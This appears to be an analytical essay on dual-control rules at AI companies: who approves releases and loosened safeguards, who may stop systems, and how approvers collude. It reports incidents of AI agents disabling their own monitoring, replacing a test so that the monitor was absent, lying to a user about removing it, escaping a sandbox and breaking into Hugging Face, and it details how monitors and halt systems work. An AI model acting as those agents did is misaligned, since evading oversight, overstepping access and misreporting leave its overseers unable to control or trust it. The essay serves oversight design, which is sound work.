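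Approval is also weaker when a company writes a standard while it is deciding whether a model meets it, because the approver cannot compare the model with a requirement that someone set before knowing the result. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires it to halt further development of a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold until it has specified the safeguards and security controls that such a model needs. When OpenAI placed its Astra model at that level in September 2026, it had not yet added those standards to the framework, according to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI had already said that its original framework, written largely in December 2023, was obsolete for models that could hack autonomously, eWeek reported. It did list measures for Astra that may have been adequate, including isolated testing, restricted network access and extra monitoring, and it had paused some training while it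 assessed the risk.

These cases cannot show how common each failure is, because they became public through lawsuits, journalism and a serious security incident. An exemption that nobody challenges leaves little trace, so wrong exemptions may be more common than the public cases suggest.

Requiring a second person to approve exemptions is still worthwhile, because deciding whether a review is necessary may take only an hour, whereas the review itself can take weeks. If the two people disagree, the review goes ahead. Anthropic already uses a similar rule for one narrow question. External review of a risk report can depend on whether the public version is "significantly redacted", and the report counts as such if any one of the RSO, the chief executive, the board or the Trust judges that it is. Anthropic could apply the same rule to whether marginal risk plays a major role in a decision.

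Under annawang's proposal, a developer would also face a penalty if it claimed that a new model was exempt from the compulsory wait and later found that it was not. This would give the developer a reason to ask whether the wait applied before using the model, but a harsh penalty could also discourage it from looking for mistakes afterwards.

### How many parties should approve

A bad approval could be catastrophic whether the model is used internally or released, so both decisions justify a second approver. The two decisions differ on the other four criteria, and a company that treats internal use as the minor one will probably put too few safeguards on it.

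Publishing the weights is the least reversible form of release, so it needs the most protection. Internal use can also be hard to reverse, because the model may have affected the company's code or the training of its successor in ways that are hard to trace.

Internal failures are also harder to notice. Users could see GPT-4o's flattery, but only the company's own monitors can catch a model that quietly weakens an internal safety test, and the model may have helped write those monitors. The approver should confirm that the monitoring works before staff get access. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, did not run on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

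A company earns money from releasing a model, so the conflict of interest in approving a release is obvious. The conflict in approving internal use is less obvious, but it affects more of the potential approvers. Researchers, engineers and even safety staff may work faster with the new model, so the company will struggle to find an employee who gains nothing from approving it. This is a strong reason to include a director or someone outside the company in the first approval for internal use.

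Major releases are rare, but new versions for staff may appear every few days, too often to review each one fully. Two parties could instead approve a model for specific users, tools and tasks, and have software enforce those limits. The same approval could cover later versions that passed a fixed set of tests. Both parties would have to decide again if a version was significantly more capable, was given wider access or failed a test, and neither could waive that rule alone.

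## Weakening a safeguard and stopping a system

Approvers judge a model with its safeguards in place, so a company also needs a rule for changing those safeguards. A sensible rule requires several parties to approve loosening a safeguard but lets one authorised person tighten a safeguard or stop a system.

Missing a real danger is much worse than interrupting a model needlessly. Suppose two people watch a running model. Each recognises a real danger 80% of the time and mistakes harmless activity for a danger 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. If either can stop the model, they stop 96% of real dangers and 19% of harmless activity. If both must agree, they stop 64% of real dangers and 1% of harmless activity. With the losses assumed earlier, 10,000 for a missed danger and 100 for a needless interruption, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real danger is above about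 1%, so the worry of one person who knows the system will usually be reason enough to stop it.

People also notice much sooner when a safeguard becomes too strict than when it becomes too lax. Customers complain within hours if a filter wrongly blocks their work, but customers it wrongly lets through have no reason to complain.

It isn't always obvious whether a change loosens a safeguard. A new line in a system prompt may look like an extra rule but cancel an older one, and switching off a monitor stops a system but also loosens a safeguard. The company should therefore judge a change by what it lets the model do, and treat doubtful cases as loosening. Stopping a system is also occasionally dangerous. If a model is halfway through replacing the passwords on a hospital network, stopping it abruptly could lock out the staff, so engineers should work out beforehand how to stop such a task safely.

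If one person can tighten a safeguard but loosening it requires two, safeguards may accumulate until the model is useless. One remedy is to let the tighter setting expire after a few days unless a second person confirms it, so that the safeguard returns to the last setting two people approved. A stopped system should not restart automatically, because it would be back in use without anyone having checked it.

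### A controlled change, step by step

Suppose a biology classifier keeps blocking ordinary questions about vaccines, and an engineer wants to raise the score at which it blocks a request. The engineer first writes a proposal that gives the new score, the reason for the change and its measured effect. At the new score, the classifier might wrongly block 80 of 10,000 ordinary questions instead of 200, but let through 15 of 500 dangerous test requests instead of 5. If the proposal reported only the drop in wrongful blocks, the change would look like a pure improvement, even though the classifier would miss three times as many dangerous requests.

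The proposal then goes to the safeguard's named owner, who knows why the company chose the current setting and must consent to a new one. Without a named owner, the engineer could ask one manager after another until somebody agreed. The owner should not also be responsible for the product whose users are complaining.

A second reviewer, from another team, tests the new setting with different dangerous requests, in case the engineer chose a score that happens to do well on the usual ones. The reviewer also checks whether the model's original approval depended on the old setting. OpenAI's May 2026 framework would help with this check, because it commits the company to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions could invalidate that reasoning. A looser classifier could be one of those conditions.

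The same framework lists the officers who may propose changes to its text. The legal department oversees those changes, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) sees the material ones, and OpenAI publishes the reasons within 30 days. The framework does not name anyone who must approve weakening an individual safeguard. OpenAI may have an internal rule for this, but its published procedure places more checks on changing the document than on weakening the classifiers the document relies on.

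Once both people agree, the build system signs the new setting, and the servers reject any setting without that signature. System prompts have to be covered too, because a prompt is ordinary text and a company may let staff edit it through a web page that bypasses the checks on code.

The company then applies the change to a small share of users. This staged rollout quickly reveals a broken filter but is a poor test of misuse. If a model receives 10 million requests a day and one in a million is a serious attempt at misuse, a rollout to 1% of traffic will include one such attempt every ten days on average. A week without incident therefore doesn't show that the new setting is safe, and testers should keep sending their own dangerous requests during the rollout.

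Every change that weakens a safeguard should have an expiry date, on which the old setting returns unless both parties renew the change. Otherwise, an exception for a two-week project may last for years because nobody remembers to remove it. Finally, the system logs the proposal, the test results and both approvals, and every day somebody else compares the settings on the servers with the approved ones. That comparison can also catch changes that bypassed the procedure.

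### Emergency access

A classifier may break overnight and block every request. The engineer on call should first restore the last approved version, which doesn't weaken the safeguard. If that fails, the company needs a way to weaken the safeguard without assembling the usual reviewers.

Many companies have emergency access for such cases. One person can act alone, but the system immediately alerts several others, limits the change to the broken part and reverses it after perhaps two hours. The next working day, someone who wasn't involved in the repair checks whether the emergency was real and whether the change went further than necessary. The reviewer should also count how often staff use emergency access, because weekly use would mean that approval by one person has become the normal procedure.

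After a review, the company can discipline an engineer and improve its rules, but it cannot take back the answers the model gave in the meantime. For safeguards against catastrophic misuse, it should therefore keep two people on call and leave the service down until both agree. NIST warns against waiting for a second person when there is an immediate threat to public safety, but an hour-long chatbot outage rarely creates one.

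### The changes to Grok's system prompt

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, twice blamed unapproved edits for the behaviour of its chatbot Grok in 2025. In February, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, said an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", according to Fortune (2025). xAI removed the instruction after users pointed it out.

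Babuschkin added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't fully absorbed xAI's culture. This may explain why the employee didn't ask anyone, but not why one person could change the instructions for every user. Culture alone doesn't protect a company from a new employee who hasn't absorbed it, or from an intruder using that employee's account.

The second change took effect at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. VentureBeat quoted xAI's statement that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that the company had investigated and reversed the change.

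By May, xAI had a review process, but somebody could change the prompt without going through it. Servers that rejected prompts without a reviewer's signature would have prevented this at any hour, because the change would have had to wait until a reviewer was available.

xAI promised stricter reviews, a monitoring team working around the clock and publication of Grok's system prompts, The Decoder reported. Only the stricter reviews would prevent an unauthorised change. The other two measures would help people notice one sooner, as users had in February. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI did not disclose what had happened to the staff involved.

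Grok's instructions caused another dispute in July 2025. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that xAI itself had told the chatbot to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. A second reviewer offers little protection against a change that the company's leaders want, because the reviewer also works for them. Publishing the prompt is more useful in that case, because outsiders can read the new instruction and object.

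### The evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI had a legitimate reason to reduce safeguards for the cybersecurity evaluations it ran in July 2026. Testers can't measure how well a model attacks if it refuses to attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was trying to learn what its models could do and which safeguards they would need when deployed.

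To test a model's hacking ability, a company only needs to relax the safeguards that make the model refuse. It can keep its monitoring, since a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and alerts a human need not affect the score. OpenAI ran its evaluations without its chain-of-thought monitors or the automated review of actions that protects its public products.

OpenAI later measured how much some of these protections might have helped. When it gave a model the system prompt and surrounding software used for ChatGPT, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the same kind of test fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also estimated that the monitoring it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate may overstate the benefit, because OpenAI had by then improved its monitoring using what it knew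 about the incident.

OpenAI's account does not name anyone who agreed to run the evaluations without monitors. The company describes the problem as a failure to extend its safeguards to all internal evaluations, so perhaps nobody made that decision. Ordinary change control begins when somebody proposes to alter a safeguard, so it can miss a new evaluation that never had a monitor. The company should make full monitoring the default for every new job and treat a request to run without it as a loosening of the safeguard.

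According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra models, it requires monitoring whenever they use tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring increases the computing power needed for the work it covers by roughly 20%, so teams that are short of computing power will have a reason to ask for exemptions.

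### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which AI agents weakened monitoring while doing routine programming. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the first happened on 3 October and the second was discovered on 6 October. In both, the agents considered whether to preserve the monitoring and then took ordinary instructions as permission to weaken it.

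*OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) describes a case in which a researcher told an agent searching the company's chat system not to post messages there. When the monitoring stalled, the agent decided that this instruction did not apply to safety alerts. A subagent working under it agreed and warned against silencing them. The first agent then reversed this decision and ordered the subagent to suppress the alerts, which the subagent did. The monitor kept recording problems, but no human received the alerts. The agent told the researcher only that no messages had been sent.

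The subagent gave the right advice but carried out the order anyway. Even if the subagent had refused, the first agent might have found another subagent or made the change itself. Without a person's consent, neither agent should have been able to change who received safety alerts.

The second agent had to copy part of one program into another. A different agent had told it never to disable the monitor. But when it passed the work to a subagent, it weakened that instruction to require monitoring "as appropriate" for the copied code, and both the agent and subagent read this as permission to leave the monitor out. They also replaced the test that guaranteed monitoring with one that required its absence. When the user asked the agent whether it had removed the monitor, it falsely said no.

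A single handover had turned a prohibition into a matter of judgement. People make the same mistake when they summarise instructions for a colleague, but a company can't expect an agent's instructions to stay intact through dozens of handovers. It needs to enforce the requirement somewhere the agents can't edit. The replaced test is another reason to do this, because a test can't protect a safeguard if whoever removes the safeguard can also rewrite the test.

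The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reported that OpenAI had seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off. OpenAI does not yet know whether agents tend to evade monitoring or fail to understand why it matters, and it plans experiments to find out. The answer will affect how the company trains its models, but the access rule should be the same either way, as it should be for dishonest and careless engineers.

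OpenAI uses an automated reviewer to check its agents' actions and has instructed it to block attempts to disable monitoring, Zorz reported. OpenAI also plans to require a documented safety argument for the monitoring of each category of work, and to automatically terminate any work that doesn't meet this requirement. Automatic termination would be the stronger protection because it would also stop a job that started without a monitor.

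### Exemptions for particular customers

A company can also weaken a safeguard for one customer. A security firm may need a model to write working attacks so that it can test its clients' defences, or a defence ministry may want to use a model for something the company's usage policy forbids. Some of these requests are reasonable. But they often come through an account manager who wants the contract, and a powerful customer can go straight to the chief executive. The engineers who own the safeguard may hear about the exemption only when somebody tells them to implement it.

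The customer's request should go through the same steps as any other loosening of a safeguard. The safeguard's owner and a reviewer who does not work in sales should agree to a written purpose, and software should limit the exemption to that purpose and to named accounts. The expiry date has to be in the contract as well as the software. Otherwise, the company may be legally bound to continue the exemption after its own approval has lapsed.

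Exempting one customer from a safeguard affects fewer people than changing it for everyone, but it can be harder to supervise. A government may run the model on a classified network where the company cannot monitor it. The company would then depend on the customer to report misuse, so a director who is not responsible for the contract should also have to approve the exemption. This would prevent one executive from deciding alone, during a negotiation, whether a particular military use is right, though it would not settle that question.

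### From an alert to a halt

Giving one person the power to stop a system doesn't help if that person hesitates or has no quick way to do it. In August 2026, OpenAI adopted a rule to limit hesitation. When its monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI says those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

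This rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. Under the opposite rule, reviewers would have to prove that the danger was real, and the model would keep running while they investigated a confusing alert. The alert may also take time, since OpenAI aims to issue one within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting concerning activity. A dangerous job could therefore run for about an hour even if everyone followed the rule.

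OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, announced in November, that tracks the models running on the company's research computers and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese report on the announcement, the monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identification number. The next time the job requests output from a model, the server checks whether the job still has permission to run and, if not, refuses the request. The stop can take up to 35 seconds because servers store permissions for a short time instead of checking them at every request. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

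If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests from the jobs it covers, which engineers call failing closed. An agent or employee who disables the system therefore stops the models instead of letting them run without it. But Control Room covers every frontier research job at OpenAI, so a fault in it could halt them all at once. Engineers will want to bypass it when that happens, and bypassing it should require two people because it removes the safeguard from every job. OpenAI's public services have separate shut-off arrangements.

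An incident on 20 September 2026 shows why a faster switch may not be enough. OpenAI's monitoring detected the problem in 15 minutes, by the company's figures, but the halt came two and a half hours after human review began, five times as long as the August rule allows for the most severe alerts. Ruiz, in *Did OpenAI lose control?*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had paused training for the second time that year after agents escaped a sandbox and probed government websites. When Control Room became public, Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, cited an alert that had not led to the expected stop as one reason for the new system.

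If the reviewers spent most of those two and a half hours deciding, Control Room would have saved very little time. Paging several teams may even slow a decision, since each can assume that another is about to act, as in Sagan's account of guards. One named person on each shift should have the duty to stop the job. Better still, the software could pause the job when the 30 minutes run out unless the reviewers act to keep it running, so that doing nothing would be safe.

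For some events, the company can stop a system without waiting for a person to decide. OpenAI now trains its models without internet access, and 日本時事新聞 reported that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that its model has reached the internet. This works because there is almost no innocent explanation for such a connection. An agent reading an unusual file is harder to judge, so stopping automatically each time would produce many more false alarms.

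### False alarms and restarting

Suppose a company runs 10,000 jobs a day and its monitor raises a false alarm on one in a thousand. Reviewers will receive ten false alarms a day, or about 300 a month. If there is one real incident a month, about 300 of every 301 alerts will be false, and reviewers will come to expect the next one to be false.

Pausing a single job is cheap. If each false alarm wastes $200 of computing time, 300 false alarms a month cost $60,000, far less than a serious breach is likely to cost. Halting all training, as OpenAI did for some of its models in 2026, is much more expensive. A company should therefore let one person stop any single job without hesitation. It should also let one person stop everything, but expect this to happen rarely.

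The false alarms create another weakness, because whoever dismisses an alert keeps the system running. In both October cases, OpenAI rated the agents' conduct below its highest severity level, the only one that pages the security team immediately, and neither run stopped automatically. A lower rating can therefore exempt an incident from the fast procedure. Two people should have to agree before anyone dismisses or downgrades a top-level alert, and another team should regularly review a sample of lower-rated alerts.

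Restarting a stopped system loosens a safeguard, so it should normally require two parties to agree. OpenAI's experience in July shows the risk. After agents caused an outage, the company opened a security incident on 5 July, blocked a known weakness, rebuilt the affected service and then resumed the cybersecurity evaluations. In late May, an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the people leading the July response did not know how significant this was. Within days of the restart, agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs on 19 July, after another security alert.

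The responders had fixed the problems they knew about. A second approver with the same incident report would probably have agreed to resume, so whoever approves a restart needs to look beyond that report. One way is to ask every team that monitors the models whether it has seen anything related, including things nobody considered serious at the time. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Its account does not name the people or teams with these powers.

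OpenAI was more cautious in the weeks after the break-in. It checked each type of work separately before allowing it to resume, moved safety research to the secured systems first, and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested smaller ones. It had earlier taken a similar approach with its model for long tasks, adding monitoring of the model's whole course of action and giving users more control before restoring limited staff access. Like a staged rollout, a gradual restart means that fewer copies of the model can exploit any flaws the repair missed.

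A reviewer who finds an obvious false alarm should be able to resume the job alone, because staff would hesitate to stop anything if every restart took a week. That reviewer must not work on the job in question. The person who ordered the stop should be able to put their concern to the approvers directly, but should not hold a permanent veto, since one stubborn employee could use it to keep a harmless system shut down.

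Someone must also find out what the system did before it stopped. In its instructions for business customers, OpenAI warns that an agent may complete an action before monitoring identifies the problem, and that stopping the agent does not undo the action. Customers have no general way to resume a conversation that monitoring has stopped. OpenAI tells them to compare the agent's actions with the intended work and review any changes it made. Whoever approves a restart inside an AI company needs the same information, because the restarted agent could use a file or password left by the previous run.

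### Matching the rule to the safeguard

Changes to safeguards vary more in severity than the other decisions do. One line in a system prompt may set the chatbot's tone, while another may help protect against biological weapons. The company should sort its safeguards into classes in advance, because an engineer who wants to make a quick edit will be tempted to call it minor. Even a short prompt deserves strong protection if it reaches millions of people, as xAI's experience shows.

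Harm done while a safeguard is weakened may be permanent and go unnoticed, even if an engineer can restore the old setting in a minute. The more dangerous the requests a weakened safeguard could miss, the less the company should rely on catching a bad change afterwards.

The people who ask to loosen a safeguard usually gain from it. Engineers get fewer interruptions, product teams get fewer complaints, and account managers get their contracts. Someone who stops a system rarely gains anything and may annoy many colleagues. This is another reason to make stopping easy and loosening hard, although a company should still check the log for anyone who uses the stop to hold up a rival team.

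Requiring two parties to approve every loosening is difficult mainly because staff may adjust prompts and classifier settings many times a week, too often for a second reviewer to study each change. For less dangerous safeguards, the two parties can agree on a range within which the owner may change a setting alone. If a classifier blocks requests that score above 0.60, they might let the owner move the limit anywhere up to 0.65. They should measure that range from the last setting they both approved, not from the current one. Otherwise, the owner could raise the limit by 0.05 every week and reach 0.80 in a month without the second party's approval.

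## Collusion between approvers, human and AI

A second approver protects a company only if that approver is willing to refuse. If two approvers secretly agree to pass a dangerous request, the second approval adds no protection. The same thing can happen without bad intent, when two friends always approve each other's requests or two AI reviewers make the same mistake.

### When collusion pays

Suppose someone gains an amount G if a dangerous request goes through, and n approvers must consent to it. The company catches a corrupt approver with probability p and then imposes a penalty F, such as dismissal. An approver who thinks only of money will want at least p × F for taking that risk. The proposer can therefore afford to bribe all of them if

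G > n × p × F

Suppose the proposer gains G = 10 from the scheme, and each of three approvers loses F = 20 if caught. If the chance of getting caught is 0.1, each approver wants a bribe of 2 to cover the expected penalty, so the bribes total 6 and the proposer keeps 4. If the company raises the chance to 0.2, each approver wants 4, the bribes total 12, and the proposer loses money.

In this formula, doubling the number of approvers has the same effect as doubling the chance of detection, but it would also delay every honest request. The formula undervalues an extra approver in one respect, because anyone who joins a conspiracy may expose it. If each approver has an independent 5% chance of exposing the whole group, the risk of exposure with three approvers is about 14%, and together they cost 8.6. With four, the risk is about 19% and the cost is 14.8, so collusion is no longer profitable.

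Harsher penalties for proposers can encourage collusion. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) models a company whose shareholders rely on an auditor to check a manager. It finds that raising the manager's punishment also raises the bribe the manager may offer the auditor, so the harshest punishment is not the best one. In the example above, suppose an honest report means the proposer pays a penalty of 5 and also loses the gain of 10. Silence is then worth 15 to the proposer, who can again afford to bribe three approvers for a total of 12. A company should therefore punish approvers who conceal a problem more harshly than proposers who have one.

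Some approvers need no bribe. If an approver's shares will gain 5 when a model comes out, and p × F is 4, the approver is already better off approving. The proposer and the approver never have to discuss it, and there is no payment for an investigator to find. In practice p × F may be close to zero, because no one can prove that an approver broke a rule by judging the evidence good enough. This is probably a more common problem at AI companies than bribery.

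### Making approvers check each other

In 1986, Jean Tirole published the first economic model of bribery in a hierarchy, with an owner, an employee with private information and one supervisor. *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) added a second, equally corruptible supervisor.

If there is only one supervisor, the employee will pay that supervisor up to everything the employee would gain from a false report. To outbid the employee, the owner has to offer the supervisor a reward of the same size, and so gains nothing by learning the truth.

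With two supervisors, the owner asks both for a report at the same time and compares them. If the reports differ, the supervisor who told the truth can prove it and receives a reward, while the liar pays a penalty. The employee now has to bribe both, so an employee who stands to gain 10 can offer each of them at most 5. If the reward and the penalty are both 6, the supervisors end up with these amounts, the first supervisor's listed first:

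| | Second supervisor tells the truth | Second supervisor lies |
|---|---|---|
| First supervisor tells the truth | 0, 0 | 6, −1 |
| First supervisor lies | −1, 6 | 5, 5 |

Each supervisor does better by telling the truth, whatever the other does. The employee therefore can't buy a false report, and the owner never has to pay the reward.

The result depends on keeping the supervisors from communicating, and Kofman and Lawarrée add that collusion becomes more likely if the same people interact repeatedly. They thought a government or large corporation could keep supervisors apart because it has many to choose from. An AI company would find this much harder because few people understand a frontier model well enough to judge it, and those people will probably work together again on the next one.

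In the model, each supervisor also learns the truth without error. In practice, two honest experts may disagree about whether an AI model can help with a weapon. If a company punished whichever one turned out to be wrong, its approvers would learn to agree with each other. The penalty should never apply to a mistaken opinion, only to hiding evidence, which an investigator can check.

Two full reviews of everything may cost too much, so Kofman and Lawarrée also considered sending the second supervisor only some of the time. But if the owner always tells the supervisors who came first, or never does, the employee can still bribe them. Collusion stops if the owner sometimes tells the second supervisor that a colleague has already reported, and the employee doesn't know when. A second supervisor who has been told can collect the reward for exposing the first, and so demands a larger bribe than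 the employee can profitably pay. An AI company could copy this by having a separate team repeat a random share of its reviews, sometimes seeing the first verdict and sometimes not.

Dividing information among approvers can also make collusion harder. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, showed that splitting regulatory tasks among several self-interested regulators can reduce each one's discretion and make collusion easier to prevent. A regulator who has only half the information about a firm can't offer to conceal all of it in exchange for a bribe. Similarly, an AI company might have one approver judge the evidence on biological weapons and another the evidence on hacking. But neither may notice a danger that is apparent only from both sets of results.

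*Internal controls, collusion, and hierarchical structure*, a thesis on the same problem, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion: when employees can collude easily, an internal control can leave the owner and employees with less money in total, even if it raises output. Although that is a reason to drop a weak control on expense claims, it is a poor reason to drop one on model weights, because the calculation leaves out harm to everyone outside the company.

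### Bribes, favours and rubber stamps

Colleagues can also collude by exchanging favours. An engineer approves a teammate's request on Monday and expects the same in return on Thursday. Neither pays the other, and each may think of it as trust. An approver may also start rubber-stamping requests without any agreement, because checking is tedious and the requests have always been fine.

In their economic model, *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) distinguish a supervisor who misreports what a check found from one who takes money not to check. They conclude that an owner can ignore the second danger if checking is likely to produce information at low cost. Ease of checking probably also matters when nobody pays the approver. Approvers have little reason to skip test results they can open with one click, but they may well sign without looking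 if they must ask three teams for the files.

A company needs different evidence to detect bribery, traded favours and rubber-stamping. Bribery may leave a payment, or an approval that no honest reading of the evidence supports. Traded favours leave a pattern in the logs, such as two people approving each other's requests far more often than anyone else does, though two specialists in the same system may do this for innocent reasons. Planted requests will reveal rubber-stamping, but they are less useful against bribery, because a bribed approver can refuse the planted request and still approve the one they were bribed to approve.

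### Whether two officials are harder to corrupt than one

Most of the evidence on joint dishonesty comes from games in which people can earn money by lying. *The collaborative roots of corruption* (Weisel and Shalvi, 2015) describes one of the best-known games. One player privately rolls a die and reports the number to a partner, who then rolls and reports too. If the numbers match, each player earns that number of euros. Honest pairs would average about 3.3 matches in 20 rounds. The pairs in the study reported an average of 16.3, according to Pacific Standard's *When Cooperation Leads to Corruption*. That was 48% more than people reported when they rolled and reported alone.

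The second player in this game resembles an approver, because the first player's lie pays nothing unless the second player goes along with it. Brazen lying fell when the researchers changed one player's payment so that the partners no longer gained together, and it fell by almost the same amount whichever player's payment they changed. A company might therefore get much of the benefit by removing the approver's stake in the result, even if the proposer keeps theirs. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* reports that a later team repeated the main version and found a similar but smaller effect.

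Students who misreport dice rolls in an experiment do not visibly harm anyone, so the game is a poor guide to decisions about dangerous models. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined data from 123 experimental treatments and 10,923 participants. It found that groups lied less when their lies harmed a third party, and less in field studies than in laboratories. Less reassuringly for AI companies, people lied more when their partners did, as a task went on, and when financial incentives were larger.

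Leib and colleagues also mention a real case that closely resembles a corrupted safety evaluation. Volkswagen engineers worked together to manipulate emissions tests so that the company's cars would meet American standards. One estimate put the damage from the cars on American roads at 59 early deaths and $450 million.

*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested approvers more directly. (The four-eyes principle is another name for dual control.) The 192 participants, in Munich, used play money worth five cents a unit. A briber could send an official up to 12 units, and the experimenter tripled the amount. An official who accepted could do the briber a favour worth 16 units. The favour cost the official 4 units and took 24 from other participants or from a donation to Doctors without Borders. Everyone kept the same partners for ten rounds.

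In some groups, two officials decided together. If they disagreed twice, they could exchange messages for a minute, and if they still disagreed, the honest choice applied, so either official could stop a corrupt deal. Officials deciding alone completed 25% of the possible deals. Two such officials deciding independently would have completed about 6%, but the pairs completed 47% when each official received the full bribe and 42% when they shared it.

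Pairs of officials were more corrupt than single officials, even though each member of a pair had a veto. Schikora's explanation, based partly on the messages, is that pairs were better at working out how to make the most money, and that this crowded out concern for the people they harmed. But a deal could also fail because the official took the bribe and gave nothing in return, so some of the difference may come from pairs keeping their promises to the briber rather than from single officials being more honest.

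*Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015) also found that groups in China and Germany were more corrupt than individuals, both when offering and when taking bribes.

Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, got a better result for the four-eyes principle, but they applied it to the people offering bribes, not the people accepting them. Requiring two people to agree before offering a bribe had no effect when they played the game once, but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. At an AI company, the nearest equivalent is requiring two engineers to sign a request before it reaches any approver.

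The results may conflict because group members in Munich, China and Germany could talk to each other, while the pairs of bribers could not. A student at the University of Passau tested this idea with 177 participants in Horten (2018), *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*. A firm could offer two officials a bribe, which succeeded only if both accepted. Half of the officials could first chat for 30 seconds.

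Chatting made the officials' decisions depend on each other but hardly changed how often each one accepted a bribe, which was 50% of the time without chatting and 52% with it. Without chatting, both officials accepted in 25% of cases, exactly what independent decisions would produce (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25). With chatting, both accepted in 41% of cases. They made the same choice half the time when they couldn't talk and 79% of the time when they could.

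This is a seminar paper whose participants played for snacks and drinks, so it is weak evidence on its own. Still, its results agree with the other experiments and suggest a simple precaution. Each approver should record a verdict before speaking to the other. They can then discuss the evidence, since one may have noticed a flaw that the other missed. Either may change a yes to a no afterwards, but changing a no to a yes should require new evidence or a third person's agreement.

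### Rotation, random assignment and outside auditors

Rotating approvers separates pairs who might otherwise start trading favours. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2023) cite evidence that corruption becomes more likely the longer two people cooperate, especially if they know each other well or can return favours. However, new approvers know less about the system, so they may miss more flaws and block more sound requests. A company can limit this problem by replacing one member of a pair at a time.

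Random assignment works faster, because the proposer does not know whom to approach. If a proposer has two friends in a pool of 12 approvers and the system picks two at random, the chance that it picks both friends is 1 in 66. In a pool of four, the chance is 1 in 6, so the method suits common requests, such as code changes, better than decisions that only a handful of people can judge. The system should also send a repeated request back to whoever refused it. Otherwise, the proposer could keep filing it until the system picked a friendlier pair.

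Neither rotation nor random assignment helps if every approver in the pool owns shares in the company. The usual remedy is an outside auditor. In Kofman and Lawarrée's 1993 model, internal auditors cost nothing but may collude, while external auditors cost money but do not collude. The model assumes that external auditors are honest, however, and a real auditor paid by the company may want its business next year. Since outside review is expensive, it makes sense to reserve it for major decisions and a random sample of the others.

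A company can also make it easier for conspirators to confess. In an article on the meta-analysis, Leib suggests forgiving whistleblowers for their own part in the wrongdoing when they come forward. This works like the reward in the two-supervisor model, because each conspirator then has to worry that another will report first. Leib also suggests zero tolerance for even small deceptions. The two policies need careful wording to work together, since staff who expect to be punished for a small lie will hide it.

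Any OpenAI employee can propose that the company publicly disclose an incident in which a safeguard failed, 日本時事新聞 reported. If staff disagree about publishing it, the Safety Advisory Group decides. This should make it harder for one team to hide an incident, but the group consists of company leaders, so the process is less useful if those leaders want to hide it.

### Collusion at the top

All the economic models include an owner who wants to know the truth and can punish liars. If the people colluding run the company, there may be no such owner. A chief executive can influence whom the company investigates or dismisses, which lowers both p and F for anyone who helps.

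Until now, large organisations have had another protection because their leaders need a lot of help. Suppose a scheme needs 100 employees who understand what they are doing, and each wants the same payment to take part. The leaders have to pay all 100, and any of them may refuse or talk to a journalist. If AI agents can do the work of 97 of them, paying the remaining three costs only 3% as much. A company's leaders could then misuse its models with fewer accomplices than almost any comparable scheme has needed in the past.

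*AI Behind Closed Doors*, an Apollo Research report by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), describes how a company that uses its best models to automate its own research might pull far ahead of everyone else while outsiders know little about what it has. The report warns of "unconstrained and undetected power accumulation" that could disrupt democratic institutions. The models that staff use may also have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the public versions. The scenario is hypothetical, and the report acknowledges how little outsiders know about companies' internal use of AI. It recommends giving staff different levels of access according to need, and telling selected government agencies what the internal models can do.

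The July 2026 version of Anthropic's safety framework addresses the same danger. Once AI can replace a company's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or has dramatically sped up AI progress, the company should be able to argue strongly that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access would get little help in causing a catastrophe. That would probably require controls or monitoring to stop staff, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around the company's policy on how its own people may use its models.

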